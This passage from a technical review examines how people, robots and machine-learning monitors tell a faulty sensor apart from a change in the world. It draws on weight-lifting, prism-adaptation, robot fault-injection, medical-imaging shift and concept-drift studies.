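Fercho and Baugh (2014), in *It's too quick to blame myself*, compared gradual and sudden changes in weight during ordinary lifting. Their 39 participants each lifted a cube 90 times. For 20 of them, the experimenters secretly swapped in a heavier cube after every ten lifts, raising the weight from 400 to 570 grams in steps of about 4%, too small to feel. The other 19 lifted the lightest cube 45 times and then the heaviest 45 times. By the end, both groups lifted the heaviest cube with the same force.

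Everyone then lifted a larger red cube. In the first three lifts, the gradual group pulled about 1 newton harder at the moment when their force was rising fastest. Fercho and Baugh had expected a difference of about 0.83 newtons if people carried over the whole increase in weight. They interpret this to mean that the gradual group had attributed the extra effort to themselves and so applied the correction to a new object. If so, the group was wrong, because the earlier cube had become heavier.

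The difference was only just statistically significant and had disappeared by the last three of ten lifts. A sudden change also produces a larger error and people are more likely to notice it, so the groups differed in more than the speed of the change. Fercho and Baugh considered whether the gradual group had concluded that the cubes' material was dense, which would be an external explanation. They thought this unlikely because it would have led people to expect a red cube to weigh about 2,000 grams and to pull much harder than they did.

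### Changing the hand or the cup

Testing whether learning transfers to another hand or object can also show how much of it is tied to each. In *Credit assignment between body and object probed by an object transportation task* (Kong, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), students used their right hand to move a cup containing 120 grams of water to a target several times. On the last lift the cup was empty. People who still expected the water raised it too high, and the extra height indicated how much weight they expected. Kong and colleagues scaled this height against trials in which the same person had practised with the hand and cup used in the last lift.

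| Last lift | People | Learning that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Other hand, other cup | 11 | 16% |
| Other hand, same cup | 19 | 41% |
| Same hand, other cup | 19 | 74% |

Keeping the same cup added about 24 percentage points to the baseline of 16%, and keeping the same hand added about 57. With the baseline, these total 98%, close to the 100% expected if the two effects simply add. The baseline came from a different group of people, so the exact split between them is uncertain.

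The participants knew that the cups were identical, and they could see the water leaving through the transparent sides. They still moved the cup as if part of what they had learned about its weight belonged to their right hand, so attribution in this task was a matter of degree even when people knew the facts.

The split probably depends on the task. In the formula above, a split of 57 to 24 corresponds to a ratio of 0.65, while a ratio of 0.4 fitted the earlier experiments. Kong and colleagues suggest that people attribute more to the object when it is an unfamiliar robot, citing small aftereffects when people let go of a robot handle. But Berniker and Kording's 2008 paper describes an experiment of this kind with large aftereffects.

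These experiments measure corrections to movements, which limits what they can show about faulty senses. Unlike a weak arm, a faulty sense changes how the world seems to a person rather than what they do to it. Someone who pulls harder on every object may have concluded that their muscles are tired or that their sense of force overstates how hard they are pulling, and measurements of lifting height and force can't show which.

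### Prism adaptation

Prism glasses change a sense directly by bending light before it reaches the eye. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018) describes the usual experiment. A person puts on prisms that shift the view by, for example, 10 degrees to the right, and at first points too far right. With practice the errors disappear. When the glasses come off, the person points too far left.

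The person could correct the errors without recalibrating, just as a rifleman whose sight is off by 10 degrees can aim 10 degrees to the other side. If he realigned the sight instead, the change would still affect his next shot after someone had repaired the rifle. Researchers therefore treat aftereffects as evidence that some realignment has occurred.

Two further tests, given after a person has worn right-shifting prisms, show which sense has changed. When asked to report when a moving light appears straight ahead, the person chooses a position too far to the right. When asked to point straight ahead while blindfolded, they point too far to the left. Petitet and colleagues report that, in several studies, the sizes of these two shifts added up to the total aftereffect in pointing at a target without seeing the hand. Part of the correction had therefore changed where people felt their arm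 to be, although the prisms had altered only vision.

Gaveau, Prablanc and colleagues (2014), in *Visuomotor adaptation needs a validation of prediction error by feedback error*, investigated what drives the recalibration. They increased the prisms' shift to about 14 degrees in steps too small for people to notice, and analysed results from nine people, each tested in two conditions. In one, people saw their hand next to the target at the end of each reach. The average aftereffect was 48 mm, a third of the 142 mm by which the prisms displaced the image. In the other, they saw their moving hand but not the target, and there was no measurable aftereffect.

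A simple account based on reafference does not easily explain the second result, since the hand appeared in the wrong place throughout every movement. Gaveau and colleagues conclude that an unnoticed mismatch between the predicted and actual view of the hand is not enough by itself. However, people saw the hand for only about half a second at a time. An earlier experiment without a target did find an aftereffect of 25%, but people saw the hand for longer, and two visible lines in the background could have served as landmarks.

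Michel, Pisella and colleagues (2007) compared gradual and sudden prism shifts in *Enhancing Visuomotor Adaptation by Reducing Error Signals*. As Gaveau and colleagues describe it, an unnoticed increase from 2 to 10 degrees left much larger and more robust aftereffects than a sudden 10-degree shift. Researchers still disagree about whether gradual exposure generally increases recalibration, according to *Awareness of Sensorimotor Adaptation to Visual Rotations of Different Size*. The same paper cites an experiment in which only 3 of 27 people noticed a 30-degree rotation of their visual feedback, so even a large disturbance can go unnoticed.

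### Making the external cause visible

If recalibration depended only on what people believed about the cause, it should stop once they could see that the cause was external. Gastrock, Modchalingam and colleagues tested this with 90 students in *External error attribution dampens efferent-based predictions but not proprioceptive changes in hand localization* (2020). The students used their right hand to move a cursor to targets, but the cursor's path was rotated 30 degrees from the hand's. One group received no explanation, and another learned about the rotation and how to counter it. For a third group, the cursor visibly jumped to the rotated path midway through every reach. The fourth group could see their hand as well as the cursor, so the error plainly came from the cursor.

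All four groups learned to hit the targets equally well. The experimenters then asked them to reach without a cursor and without using any strategy. Every group still showed an aftereffect, but it was much smaller in the group that had seen their hands.

A robot moved each participant's hidden right hand, and the participant pointed with the left hand to where the right hand felt to be. The last column of the table gives the average shift in felt position divided by the standard deviation across people.

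| Group | People | Relative shift in felt position |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 1.09 |
| Told about the rotation | 21 | 1.01 |
| Saw the cursor jump | 20 | 1.08 |
| Saw their own hand | 29 | 0.44 |

The felt position shifted in every group, even in people who had watched their hand and the cursor go to different places. Gastrock and colleagues suggest that the cursor stood in for the hand because the task was to bring the cursor to the target. They conclude that knowing the cause is external does not affect this kind of recalibration, but the data support only the weaker claim that it persists. Relative to how much people varied, the shift was less than half as large in the group that saw their hands, which could mean that the shift was smaller or that people varied more.

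People can also locate a hand by predicting where their own command has sent it. To isolate this prediction, Gastrock and colleagues compared trials in which people moved the hand themselves with trials in which the robot moved it. The prediction had changed in the first three groups. The group that saw their hands showed no sign of a change, but a direct comparison between that group and the one without an explanation was inconclusive. Wilke, Synofzik and Lindner had already argued in *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes* (2013) that people recalibrate such predictions when they attribute the error to themselves.

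People can also learn to correct a movement without any change in where they feel their hand is. In *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, people who learned from sensory errors misjudged their hand's position by 8.8 degrees afterwards, while those who learned from rewards showed no significant shift.

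## Experiments on robots with induced faults

Experimenters have to infer from people's movements what those people blame for an error. Robots are easier to study because researchers can cause a fault on purpose and check whether a program identifies it. A single natural anomaly may take hundreds of drone flights to appear, according to Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026), who collected data from 1,396 real flights in *UAV-SEAD*. They define an anomaly as an error in the drone's estimated position or motion, whether the sensors, the software or the environment caused it. Their data are therefore more useful for testing whether a program detects an anomaly than whether it identifies the cause.

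### One monitor for images and one for outputs

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish a failing camera from a new environment. In a flight simulator, a neural network estimated from each camera image how far a taxiing aircraft was from the runway's centreline and how far its heading was off, and a controller used those estimates to steer.

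One monitor tracked the images and another tracked the estimates. Hindy and colleagues expected a degraded camera to change the images but not the distribution of the estimates. A new airport should change both, because its runway looks different and has a different width. If only the image monitor raises an alarm, this therefore suggests a camera fault, whereas an alarm from the estimate monitor suggests a change in the environment.

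Each monitor uses a neural network that tries to tell newer data from older data. If nothing has changed, the network can only guess, and it is right half the time. The monitor turns its guesses into a score,

M = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)^n

where S is the number of correct guesses out of n. The score starts at 1. Each correct guess multiplies it by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54. These two factors average 1, so while the network is only guessing, the expected score after the next guess equals the present score. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

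When there is nothing to detect, the monitor's score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 coins, because a higher chance would raise their expected total above the 1 coin they started with. The monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches 100, so the chance that it ever gives a false alarm is at most 1%. With two monitors, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2%.

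The table shows the average number of samples before an alarm. The older method, published by Vovk in 2020, also uses martingales but scores how unusual each sample is compared with earlier ones.

| Change | Hindy and colleagues | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, image noise | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Aircraft, new airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Floating robot, image noise | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Floating robot, new starting point | 18.20 | 58.3 |

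The score takes at least 13 samples to pass 100, even if every guess is correct, so an average of 14.92 is close to the fastest possible. Neither method gave a false alarm in the runs without a change. The floating robot was a physical "free-flyer" that glides almost without friction on a granite table and uses its camera to dock with a target. Its "new environment" was a starting point about a metre from the usual one, and the researchers added the noise to its images in software.

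The 1% bound limits false alarms but not wrong diagnoses. In a further aircraft experiment, both monitors eventually reacted to both changes. With noise added to the images, the image monitor raised an alarm after 15.51 samples on average and the output monitor after 26.15. At the new airport, the image monitor took 22.72 samples and the output monitor 16.41. The diagnosis therefore depends on which alarm comes first, and this rule gave the right diagnosis in every trial of these two changes. When the researchers halved the images' brightness and added a third monitor for brightness, that monitor raised the first alarm in 89% of trials.

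Hindy and colleagues also measured how a wrong diagnosis affects the network's accuracy. The remedy was to replace the camera if it was bad, or to retrain the network with extra weight on recent data if the airport was new. The table gives the mean squared error of the network's estimates, which was 0.17 before either change.

| Remedy | Image noise | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
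| Retraining with equal weights | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| The remedy for the other cause | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| The correct remedy | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Replacing a working camera at the new airport was the worse mistake because it achieved almost nothing, whereas retraining on noisy images removed nearly two thirds of the error the noise had added.

In simulated runs of 1,000 steps, the monitored aircraft never crashed, whereas one on a fixed maintenance schedule crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average. This comparison provides little evidence about attribution, because scheduled maintenance included every remedy each time, so the crashes came from acting too late rather than from choosing the wrong remedy.

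### When a sensor fault changes the outputs

The output monitor checks the network's estimates, not the aircraft's position. Added noise fits the assumption that a degraded camera doesn't affect the outputs, at least while the noise is mild enough for the network to find the centreline. The researchers increased the noise gradually. At full strength, it made the estimates so poor that the aircraft left the runway after about 105 steps, which helps explain why the output monitor eventually reacted.

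The assumption would fail if a bump turned the camera 5 degrees to the left. The images would be as sharp as before and show the same runway, but every heading estimate would be wrong by roughly 5 degrees. Because this error is large and constant, the output monitor could easily raise the first alarm. The operator would then retrain the network for a new environment instead of straightening the camera.

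The method could also make the opposite mistake. Snow beside the runway would change the images without changing the aircraft's path, and the method would probably attribute the change to the camera. The experiment avoided this case because the new airport's runway was wider and the researchers made the aircraft swing further from side to side to match, so the outputs were certain to change.

A more specific monitor doesn't solve this problem by itself. The brightness monitor can show that the images have become darker, but dusk and a dirty lens both have this effect.

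### Testing candidate faults with a world model

In robotics, a world model is often a neural network that predicts what a camera will show next from the current view and the robot's command. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to diagnose faults without retraining it.

Suppose a robot arm receives a command to move 10 centimetres to the right but moves 9.8 centimetres to the right and 1.7 centimetres forward. The program ACTUS uses the world model to predict what the camera would have shown under various faults, such as weaker movement or movement in a rotated direction. A rotation of 10 degrees best fits what the camera showed. ACTUS can rotate later commands by 10 degrees the other way so that the arm goes to the planned position.

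A simpler monitor would raise an alarm whenever the model's total prediction error became large. Li and colleagues prove that this confuses the fault with the model's own mistakes. In one dimension, let b be the model's usual error and f the extra error due to the fault. The squared error is

(b + f)² = b² + 2bf + f².

If b is 2 and f is −1, the squared error falls from 4 to 1, so the fault makes the model look more accurate. A weak motor can have a similar effect because the arm moves less, which leaves the model less movement to predict.

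Total error also hides small faults in noise. Suppose the model predicts 200 numbers, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 1. The total squared error is about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A fault that shifts the prediction by 3 units in one direction adds only 9 to that total, too little to notice. But measured along that direction alone, the shift is three times the standard deviation.

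ACTUS therefore measures the model's usual error in fault-free runs and corrects for it. It then keeps only the part of the remaining error that lies along the directions in which the candidate faults would shift the prediction. In simulated tasks with two simultaneous faults, it identified the dominant one in 59 of 64 cases.

The correction also improved performance. In a simulated block-pushing task, faults in carrying out commands reduced the planner's success rate from 87.3% to 65.0%, and ACTUS raised it to 86.2%. Five other methods instead adapted the world model to the new data. The best of them gained 2.3 percentage points, and the other four made performance worse. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods may have made the fault part of the model.

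They then added a 10-degree offset to the base joint of a real arm. The joint's readings showed no error, but ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees using a camera on the arm's wrist. Correcting for this rotation reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm. The arm's endpoint normally varied by 3.2–5.1 mm when the arm repeated a movement, so almost none of the fault's effect remained.

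In this test the joint readings were the faulty observation channel and the camera was the anchor. ACTUS considers only faults that change how the robot carries out commands. If the camera had twisted in its mount instead, the arm would also have appeared to move in the wrong direction, and ACTUS might have "corrected" a working arm. It has a separate warning for errors that no candidate fault explains, but this would not identify the camera as the cause.

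ACTUS also compares each estimate with fault-free reference movements from the same session, because the arm behaves slightly differently from one session to the next. Li and colleagues prove that, without this comparison, no number of runs within a session can reveal a fault smaller than that variation. But a fault already present in the reference movements would become part of the baseline.

### Diagnosing a crane from outside

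Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, diagnosed a human-operated crane using only external cameras, as an operator might have to do with old machinery that lacks suitable sensors. Their system, AWARE, produces two signals. The first is an estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as each motor's strength, based on its recent movements. The second is the error in predicting the crane's next movement.

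The experiment used 240 runs of a real crane. In 80, nothing was wrong. In 40, something hit the load or its cable, and in 120, the researchers slowed one of the three motors to 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its normal speed. The estimate of hidden properties mostly detected the milder slowdowns, which resembled cases in the simulated training data. The prediction error was much better than this estimate at detecting collisions.

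Using cameras alone, AWARE correctly identified the slowed motor in 88% of cases, compared with 93.3% when it used precise motion tracking, motor sensors and joystick readings. The researchers recorded each run both ways at once, so the difference shows how much the noisier camera data reduced accuracy. Detection declined more with cameras alone. On a scale where random signals score 0.17 and a perfect detector scores 1, AWARE's score fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and the best competing method's fell from 0.90 to 0.61.

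Beddow and colleagues wanted to study faults in the crane, so they removed runs with perception failures, such as a blocked camera or a load that left the field of view. The results therefore don't show whether AWARE can tell a crane fault from a camera fault, and the 88% applies only when the cameras are already known to be working. If an error in the camera measurements made one joint appear to move 25% too slowly, it would look much like a motor running at 75%.

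Beddow and colleagues warn that a harmless change in operating conditions, such as different ground under a mobile robot, may trigger false alarms.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) presents a gauge-inspection system that sorted a robot's videos into successes, known failures and anomalies with over 90% accuracy. The anomaly class includes shadows, glare and blur, so it combines changes in the scene with problems in the image. Sorting videos this way may be enough to decide whether to trust a gauge reading, but it isn't enough to decide whether the lens needs cleaning.

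### Changing both the sensors and the surroundings

Few experiments test attribution directly by damaging a robot's sensor in some trials, changing its surroundings in others, and counting how often a program mistakes one for the other.

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) injected 37 faults into the sensors of a simulated four-legged robot, including constant errors, frozen values, drift, missing readings and spikes. One of the severe faults, a constant gyroscope error of 0.3 radians per second (about 17 degrees per second), kept the robot from walking properly in all 16 runs.

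Ziegler and colleagues' monitor works without access to the inside of the robot's controller. It uses a simpler model that imitates the controller by combining a regular walking rhythm with corrections from each sensor. When the corrections are unusual for that point in the stride, the monitor identifies the sensor that contributes most to the deviation as the faulty one. On recordings from faulty runs, it identified the right sensor for 27 of the 37 faults. The researchers had selected ten of the faults partly because early versions of the method did well on them.

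The live test used 20 of the faults, and in half the runs the robot was also pushed sideways. Separate runs without a fault included pushes, sensor noise or both.

| True condition | Runs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault, with or without a push | 640 | 454 (71%) | 186 (29%) |
| No fault, but noise, a push or both | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| No fault, noise or push | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The monitor thus never reported a push as a sensor fault, although the robot failed to walk as commanded in 29 of the 48 disturbed runs. With only 48 such runs, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 7%. The 29% in the first row are faults the monitor missed. It could not have attributed them to the surroundings, because it has no way to report a push. When it reported a fault, it also replaced or corrected the readings of the sensor it had identified as faulty. With this correction,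 the robot walked successfully in 382 of the faulty runs, up from 259.

The timing of the test made the monitor unlikely to raise an alarm after a push. The monitor divides a run into one-second windows and raises an alarm only if roughly three quarters of them look abnormal. The sensor faults were present from the start, but the push came at six seconds, after five normal windows. That left only 14 of the run's 19 windows, so a push could hardly trigger an alarm even if the robot never recovered. For the same reason, the monitor would probably miss a sensor fault that began at six seconds. Ziegler and colleagues also set whether the monitor should allow for sensor noise, which a robot in use would have to determine itself.

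*BayesCPF* (2025) varied both causes in a simpler setting, where robots with deteriorating sensors observe a floor of black and white tiles. This is the rain detector's problem again, and some floors make it much harder than others. The table assumes that a sensor is equally accurate for both colours:

| Floor | Reports of black, sensor 100% accurate | Reports of black, sensor 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
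| 55% black | 55% | 51% |
| 95% black | 95% | 59% |

On the first floor, the rate of black reports barely depends on the sensor's accuracy, so the robots can hardly use it to detect deterioration. In tests with severe deterioration, assuming the wrong speed of deterioration had little effect on the robots' errors, but starting with a wrong value for the sensor's accuracy increased them. The robots therefore relied on a good initial calibration.

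A robot can also move to tell the causes apart. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025) predict the results of several reliability tests under each possible fault and compare them with the actual results in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. In their example, a camera-guided space robot turned to get more informative views, which allowed it to distinguish sensor damage from a moving scene and from poor viewing conditions. The example includes changes in both the world and the sensing channel, but a single scenario can't establish how often the method would confuse them elsewhere.

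*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests robots under 42 kinds of change, including moved objects and camera failures, but it measures how well they complete their tasks, not whether they can identify the change. *VLA-Scope* (2026) detects unfamiliar camera images or instructions, then sorts them by the kind of change, such as camera viewpoint, visual appearance or object layout. These categories separate a moved camera from a moved object, but a change in appearance could come from either the lighting or the camera.

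*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) found that most diagnostic models for self-driving cars learn from datasets dominated by bad weather, with few hardware, calibration or software faults. A model trained on such data has little opportunity to learn to tell bad weather from a sensor fault, and the two can produce very similar images. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial lens dirt, water and scratches to driving images, and some of its dirt patterns imitate fog.

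*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) injects internal damage and environmental interference into cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. It compares the same driving system with and without each fault to find which faults make the system unsafe. The experimenters know the cause in every run, so the driving system never has to identify it.

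Comparing two sensors can help detect a shift in their alignment. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025) checks whether camera images and LiDAR measurements still line up, since vibration and temperature changes can move the sensors after a car leaves the factory. A new street changes the data from both sensors but shouldn't change their alignment. A misalignment alone doesn't show which sensor has moved.

Possenti and colleagues have released software that could support a fuller test. It can add 94 kinds of camera, LiDAR and radar fault to existing recordings, at four levels of severity, and it labels every affected frame with the type of fault. They demonstrate it with example images and scans but do not test a diagnostic program. Researchers could add the same faults to recordings from clear and foggy days, then count how often a diagnostic program misclassifies a dirty lens as fog or fog as a dirty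 lens.

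## Experiments on datasets with known changes

Hospital image archives often record which scanner took an image and who the patient was, so researchers can use them to test attribution without damaging any equipment. They can choose images for a test set to create a change with a known cause, then check whether a program identifies that cause. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) did this with chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*.

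### Sorting changes in medical images

Their program decides whether a disease has become more or less common (prevalence shift), the images have changed in some other way (covariate shift), or both. It needs no diagnoses for the new images. For a model that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, it works as follows:

1. It compares the new X-rays with up to 2,000 reference X-rays in two ways. One test compares the model's outputs, meaning the probabilities it assigns to pneumonia. The other compares features, which are numbers that a separate neural network computes from each image. That network learned without labels, so its features describe the image in general and not only signs of disease.
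2. If either test finds a difference, the program uses the model's outputs to estimate how common pneumonia is in the new images.
3. It resamples the reference set to match. If pneumonia seems to have risen from 10% to 30%, it draws a reference set in which 30% of the X-rays show pneumonia.
4. It tests the features again. If they now match, the verdict is prevalence shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the program checks the outputs. Outputs that differed before the resampling and match after it mean that both have changed. Otherwise, the verdict is covariate shift alone.

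Roschewitz and colleagues drew 200 test sets for each change they studied. The table gives average accuracies, with a range where results differed between image collections.

| What changed | New images | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or site | 500 | 89% |
| Scanner or site, and prevalence | 1,000 | 77–100% |
| Patients' sex, and prevalence | 1,000 | 75–97% |

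The 89% for mammograms comes from 250 examinations of four images each. When only the patients' sex changed, 500 images were enough for over 90% accuracy in all but one case.

The 100% comes from the retinal photographs, where the "scanner" change was a change of site. Roschewitz and colleagues combined collections from India, France and the United States and varied how much each contributed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses the same three sources and lists scanner, prevalence and population as all changing between them. The two collections with scanner records gave 77% and 79%.

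With 250 mammogram examinations, the output test alone detected only 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from an untrained network. The mammogram model sorts breasts into four density classes, so it outputs only four probabilities. A new scanner can change the contrast or texture of every image while barely changing the distribution of those probabilities, but the features keep much more information about the image.

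The output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes in patients' sex on chest X-rays, for much the same reason. This is a problem for the rule Hindy and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft, which was to suspect the camera when the images changed but the outputs did not. Anyone applying that rule to these X-rays would wrongly attribute the change to the scanner when a hospital had started to see more women.

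Roschewitz and colleagues' program avoids that mistake only because it never tries to separate a new scanner from a new mix of patients. Both count as covariate shift, so that label is correct for either. The 89% therefore measures how often the program distinguished a scanner change from a change in prevalence, which did not require it to identify the scanner as the cause. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also monitoring information such as patients' age and sex, although that can only reveal changes in recorded attributes.

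A sensor fault can distort even the estimate of prevalence. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 20% of patients are sick, so it flags 24% of all patients. A new scanner then raises the share of healthy patients flagged to 20%, and the total rises to 32%. An estimate that assumes the old error rates gives a prevalence of 31%. After resampling to that prevalence, the share of flags matches but the features still differ, so the result indicates that both prevalence and the scanner have changed, when only the scanner has. The real method compares whole distributions of probabilities, which may expose some of these cases, but it will still give the wrong result if the scanner's effect is similar enough to that of higher prevalence.

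### What the labels add

If someone supplies labels for the new data, a monitor can check directly whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, proposes a monitor based on a guessing game. Mix equal numbers of old and new records, and let Z be the group that a record comes from. How well can a program guess Z from the input X, and how much better does it do if it also sees the label Y? The answer splits exactly into two parts:

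I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The left side is the information the whole record gives about its group. On the right, I(Z; X) is the part the input gives by itself, and I(Z; Y | X) is what the label adds once the input is known. The total can't exceed 1 bit because there are two equally likely groups.

If P(Y|X) has not changed, the label adds no information about the group beyond what the input gives, however different the inputs are. Suppose instead that the input distribution is unchanged and each input has one definite label, but the labelling rule has changed for 30% of inputs. The label then identifies the group with certainty for those inputs and gives no information about it for the rest, so I(Z; Y | X) is 0.3 bits.

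In practice, the monitor trains one classifier to predict Z from X and a second to predict Z from X and Y, then subtracts the second's error on held-out records from the first's. If the first classifier is poor, the second may detect a difference in the inputs that the first missed, which makes the label seem to matter. Oda's companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), proves that the result can be too high by at most the first classifier's excess error and too low by at most the second's.

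The monitor classifies drift as "real" if the label adds information and "virtual" if only the inputs have changed. Oda recommends retraining after real drift, but the existing model can usually stay in use after virtual drift.

Oda tested the monitor on artificial streams of 20,000 records, in which any change came halfway through. Two kinds of stream had a new labelling rule, one had new inputs and one had no change. In 40 runs the monitor gave no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type correctly, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%. It took 500 to 1,650 records to react to a change. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every rule change. Detectors that track a model's mistakes can't distinguish a new rule from new inputs, and a policy of always retraining used 2,000 labels on the stream with new inputs to raise accuracy from 89.4%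 to 89.6%.

A third verdict, "incomparable", covers cases where old and new inputs barely overlap. If a room thermometer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, readings of 18 to 23 become readings of 64 to 73. The reading alone then identifies which period a record comes from, so I(Z; X) is 1 bit and the label's share is zero. That zero doesn't show that the relation between reading and label is intact, because there are no old readings of 70 to compare with the new ones. The monitor therefore returns "incomparable" when I(Z; X) exceeds 0.9 bits. None of the benchmark's changes came near that limit, so the monitor's perfect record on the benchmark doesn't test this verdict, which large sensor faults are likely to receive.

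The monitor also has to wait for labels. When Oda delayed them by 1,000 records, real drift took 2,300 records to detect instead of 1,300, but the delay didn't affect detection of virtual drift. A hospital that waits weeks for biopsy results would face a similar delay in detecting real drift.

### Why neither verdict identifies the sensor

"Real" and "virtual" do not correspond to "world" and "sensor", although the names suggest it. Which term applies depends on whether the labels are independent of the reading, as with the office worker's notes on whether the room was too warm. Suppose a hospital program uses body temperature to predict whether a patient has an infection. The labels could come from a laboratory test, or a computer could assign the label "fever" to any reading of 38°C or more.

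| What happened | Label from a laboratory test | Label "fever" from the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer reads 0.5 degrees too high | Real | Virtual |
| More feverish patients, same infection risk at each temperature | Virtual | Virtual |
| New infection that causes little fever | Real | Virtual or no alarm |

When the label comes from the laboratory test, a faulty thermometer and a new infection produce the same result. Retraining would correct the program's predictions in both cases, but nurses would still be using the faulty thermometer. When the label is computed, the recommended response is to leave the model unchanged, and nobody checks the thermometer.

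Oda's test on real data has a similar ambiguity. The INSECTS dataset contains sensor recordings of insects made while the temperature followed a controlled cycle, with five known change points. At every change point, the monitor detected changes in both the inputs (0.38 to 0.45 bits) and what the labels added (0.19 to 0.35 bits). It also detected that three of the six periods shared nearly the same relation between recording and species. This helps in choosing which old model to reuse, but the result would look the same whether the temperature had altered the insects or the sensor.

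### Adapting to mild changes

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to the same distinction. It ranks the model's error on each new record against its errors on earlier records. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. WATCH bets that the ranks are not equally likely and, like Hindy and colleagues' monitors, raises an alarm when its winnings grow too large.

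When a separate monitor detects a change in the inputs, WATCH gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones. If a clinic starts seeing more young patients, for example, WATCH compares the model's errors with those on earlier young patients. If WATCH still raises an alarm after this adjustment, the inputs have changed too much for it to adapt. An alarm when the input monitor has detected no change suggests that the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

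On three real datasets with a harmful change in that relation, WATCH needed 116 to 190 records on average to react, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method with a similar guarantee against false alarms.

WATCH's tolerance of mild changes is less helpful when the cause is a failing camera. Prinster and colleagues altered the brightness of small photographs. WATCH adapted without an alarm when they applied the mildest alteration to under half of the images, and also when they applied a medium one to 60%. It raised an alarm only when they applied the most severe alteration to 70%. This suits someone who wants reliable predictions, but a maintenance engineer would want to know about the camera earlier. The engineer would have to watch the input monitor, which can't distinguish a dirty lens from a darker scene.

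Oda programmed a version of WATCH and compared it with the two-axis monitor. WATCH detected strong changes much faster, taking 34 to 51 records on one kind of stream. It missed a subtler change of rule in three of five cases and gave false alarms on two of five streams without a change. These results come from a small number of cases, using Oda's own version of a competitor's method and a benchmark that gives no credit for adapting.

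A larger benchmark shows that the field's usual tests reveal little about sensors. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and ran 14 detectors. One detector that looks only at inputs ranked first on every dataset when columns suddenly changed places, as they might if somebody swapped two cables, but close to last when labels changed. In another test, they removed all records in which some quantity exceeded its median, and they note that this could represent a new policy or a sensor that no longer registers high values. The benchmark gives a detector the same score for noticing the change in either case.

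### Restoring a model's features

Repair can work well once someone has established that the measuring system caused the change. Feature restoration, a histogram-matching method from Eastwood and colleagues, retrains a network without labels. It works layer by layer from the input, because a blurred or brighter image mostly needs different processing at the start. The table gives the percentages of images classified correctly in 2021.

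| Images | Original conditions | Changed, no repair | After restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters, average distortion | 89.4 | 29.5 | 86.1 |
| Handwritten characters, severe distortion | 89.4 | 3.8 | 84.6 |
| Photographs of objects | 95.3 | 57.8 | 89.4 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 99.3 | 55.8 | 89.7 |

The tissue slides are the only natural change in the table. On these slides, updating the network's internal averages alone gave 84.0%, and training the network on its own guesses gave 90.6%, slightly better than restoration. Restoration had a clearer advantage when there was little data. Eastwood and colleagues also used some labelled images from the new conditions to choose between versions of the model, which a hospital would rarely be able to do.

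Later work suggests that a scanner's influence can be harder to remove. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) examines networks that classify white blood cells. Removing the three directions in which the features differed most between scanners improved general-purpose image networks by about 0.13 to 0.15 on new scanners. A network specialised in blood cells improved by only 0.01 to 0.05.

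The more serious risk is that restoration hides a real change in the world. Suppose a model learned from slides, 20% of which showed a tumour. The hospital then becomes a referral centre, and 50 of every 100 slides show one. The scanner is the same and the model finds all 50. An engineer notices that the outputs have changed, blames the scanner and runs feature restoration. The method also restores the original distribution of the scores the model uses to make its final decision. If it succeeds fully, only about 20 slides in 100 will again get a high tumour score. Even if all 20 are real tumours, the model now misses 30, while the engineer's charts look normal again.

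The tests with distorted characters and photographs could not have revealed this, because each distorted set shows the same things as the original and so has the same mix of classes.

### Gas sensors that drift for years

Drift in gas sensors is a natural fault that researchers can study while knowing which gas is present. Metal-oxide sensors change their electrical resistance when a gas reacts at their surface, and this response drifts as the sensors age and become contaminated. Researchers can measure the drift by releasing the same gas a year later and comparing the responses.

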